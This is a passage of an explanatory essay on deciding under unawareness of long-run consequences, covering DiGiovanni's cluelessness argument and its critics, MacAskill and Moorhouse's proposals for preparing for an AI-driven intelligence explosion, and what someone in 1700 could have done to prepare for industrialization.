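Anthony DiGiovanni argues that this problem has no solution for people who want to do the most good for everyone, everywhere and at all times. In a series of posts that includes *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), and in a later summary, *Cluelessness* (2026), the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To prefer one action to another on these grounds, a person needs a reason to expect that its total consequences are better.
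2. If the person's understanding of the consequences is too coarse, there is no such reason, and the two actions cannot be compared.
3. Because of unawareness, everyone's understanding of the total consequences of any action is that coarse.
4. So nobody is justified in preferring any action to another on these grounds.

DiGiovanni represents the value of an action by a range instead of a single number. Suppose the council thinks there is a 10 percent chance of an unlisted case, but has no idea whether such cases would on average mean a loss of 50, a gain of 50 or something in between under the long contract. The long contract's expected value could then be anything from 4 to 14, while the yearly contract's is 7.2. Because the long contract is better under some assumptions about the unlisted cases and worse under others, the council could not say, by DiGiovanni's standard, which contract is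 better.

This conclusion applies to effects on the whole future, including the results of superintelligence and space colonisation. DiGiovanni would not apply it to most everyday decisions, because people understand how these work and have often succeeded at similar ones. DiGiovanni also does not say that nothing matters, since people could still have reasons to be honest or compassionate.

One reply, which DiGiovanni attributes to the philosopher William MacAskill and to Nate Soares, is that unknown good and bad effects cancel out because we can't tell which are greater. DiGiovanni answers that discovering a new effect would upset the balance. This objection is not enough on its own, because someone who gives a covered coin a 50 percent chance of heads also expects to revise that estimate when the coin is uncovered. But the coin's two similar sides are a reason for choosing 50 percent,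 and nothing comparable shows that an action's unknown effects balance exactly.

The EA Forum, a discussion site about doing as much good as possible with limited resources, held a *Cluelessness Critiques Week* in August 2026 for criticism of the argument. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, an essay posted in response, distinguishes between finding a question very difficult and believing that nobody could reasonably answer it. Using nuclear war as its main example, the essay argues that we can reasonably expect starting one to be bad for the world, and that we should doubt DiGiovanni's premises before we doubt that.

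A commenter objected that the survivors of a nuclear war might be more peaceful and so less likely to die out later. Someone could argue from this that the war would be good overall, and the commenter asked why anyone should trust the essay's judgement over that person's. The author replied that people can demand proof of any belief, including the belief that the past is a guide to the future. This shows that a judgement isn't unreasonable merely because it lacks proof. But people constantly test their expectations about the near future, and nobody has ever checked a forecast of an action's total effects.

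The essay's author also replied to the same commenter with an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Two holidays, one in the Alps and one at the beach, are so different that you have no preference between them, even if someone adds $20 to either. The tickets are in two closed bags, and one bag also contains $20. Hare argues that you should take the bag with the money, although you know you would have no preference if you saw which ticket each bag held. Similarly, saving a child's life is a reason to act even if you expect a fully informed person could not compare the results.

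The example works because you have no information about which bag contains which ticket. With real actions, people often have some information pointing each way, as in the conversation about seat belts. The essay accepts that such cases require judgement, and suggests assuming by default that actions with good visible effects are more likely to be good than bad in the long run.

The dispute has limited consequences for most decisions about future technology. A city that wants safe drinking water for the next fifty years does not need to add up effects across the whole future. DiGiovanni's argument matters most to people whose only reason for a policy is its effect on the very distant future.

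### Preparing before the technologies are known

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider what people could do now if AI is about to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They list the challenges they expect, such as new weapons and the seizure of power by whoever controls the AI, but admit that the list leaves out technologies nobody has imagined, "which might be most of them".

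MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such speed by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. People would have had almost no time to think about each invention after it appeared, so earlier preparation would have mattered more.

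MacAskill and Moorhouse favour two kinds of preparation: measures that improve decisions in general, and specific measures that seem good in many possible futures. Their recommendations require very different amounts of knowledge about what is coming:

| Recommendation | What people need to be able to describe |
|---|---|
| Help competent and responsible people into positions of power | Nothing about the new technologies |
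| Let officials use AI advice, and train them in it | Present-day AI, but not what it will invent |
| Spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries | The hardware that AI runs on |
| Agree on a sign that the explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers | A way to measure AI's share of research |
| Allow missions beyond the Solar System only with wide international agreement | The function of the spacecraft, but not their mechanism |
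| Work out rights for digital people | Some of their properties, such as that someone could restart them from a saved copy |

People can watch for the sign that the explosion has begun without knowing what will cause it, as in the scenario where demand for gas lamps falls by half. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest similar conditions for agreements about space. For example, limits on claiming resources there could take effect only once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Countries would commit to such an agreement in advance but give up little if the condition is never met.

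They also explain why waiting can close off options. Two rival countries might agree today that whichever develops superintelligence first will share the benefits, since each would rather be sure of 20 percent of the world's resources than have a 20 percent chance of all of them. Once one country has developed it, that country no longer has a reason to sign. New treaties can also take years to negotiate. But they see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology now, because it will probably arrive late, when advanced AI could help.

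Recommendations that need no description of the technology still rest on assumptions. Better advice helps whoever receives it, including a dictator, which is partly why MacAskill and Moorhouse also want safeguards against concentrated power. They suggest slowing the explosion with regulation, but also starting it earlier so that it is spread over a longer time. Both proposals are meant to allow more time to think, so whether research should go faster or slower this year depends on which would work better.

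MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that, as with home insurance, people would lose little from much of this preparation if the intelligence explosion never came. This is convincing for training officials, but less so for delaying useful technology, because longer delays deprive people of more of its benefits.

### What someone in 1700 could have done

One way to test such advice is to imagine applying it in past centuries. EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* collects several examples. The philosopher Nick Beckstead imagines a reader in 1500 who learns of the telephone from a novel and wants to help future people communicate. Drafting designs would be useless, but the reader could help by becoming a teacher or opposing threats to science. The writer Gwern Branwen imagines someone in England in 1500 who tries to save humanity by studying the Devil and the Apocalypse, but who would have done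 more good by contributing to science or economic growth. Tomasik thinks an altruist in 1800 could have guessed that peace, wisdom and good institutions would matter.

The year 1700 is a good test because a careful observer could have foreseen the broad outline of industrialization. Thomas Savery had patented a steam-driven pump for mines in 1698. From it, the observer could have concluded that coal-burning engines would one day do much of the work of horses, water wheels and human hands, and that people would crowd into towns to work beside them.

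This person could have followed the general advice by teaching mathematics or paying for experiments. But helping the economy grow was not automatically good. An English investor in 1700 could have bought shares in the Royal African Company, which traded in enslaved people. Avoiding that investment required no foresight, since Quakers in Pennsylvania had already written a protest against slavery in 1688.

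The outline would also have supported some specific measures that didn't require knowing how an engine worked. In 1661 John Evelyn complained about London's coal smoke and proposed moving the worst trades out of the city. Anyone who expected far more coal-burning had a stronger reason to support him. There was also a case for relaxing an English law of 1662 that let parishes send poor newcomers back to where they came from, because it would cause more hardship as more people moved to find work.

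Money left to later generations could also have helped, if its purpose was broad enough. When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to lend to young tradesmen who had served an apprenticeship. He had not foreseen that these borrowers would become scarce as industry grew and apprenticeships declined. The money survived because its managers found other ways to invest it. After two hundred years the two funds held more than six million dollars, which was less than Franklin had calculated.

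The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that such examples are a good guide to the present. Most of the risk of human extinction now comes from technologies developed since the middle of the twentieth century, so people can target particular dangers, which nobody could do in 1700. Ord also points out that general improvements already receive tens of thousands of times as much money as work on these dangers. Both points are reasons to work on specific dangers rather than general improvements, but they apply only to dangers we can name. The historical examples are also easy to choose with hindsight, because we already know that science and peace mattered.

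Nobody in 1700 could have planned for the greenhouse effect, because scientists did not discover it until the nineteenth century. But some people were already recording the weather. The longest instrumental temperature record, from central England, begins in 1659, and climate scientists now use it to measure warming.
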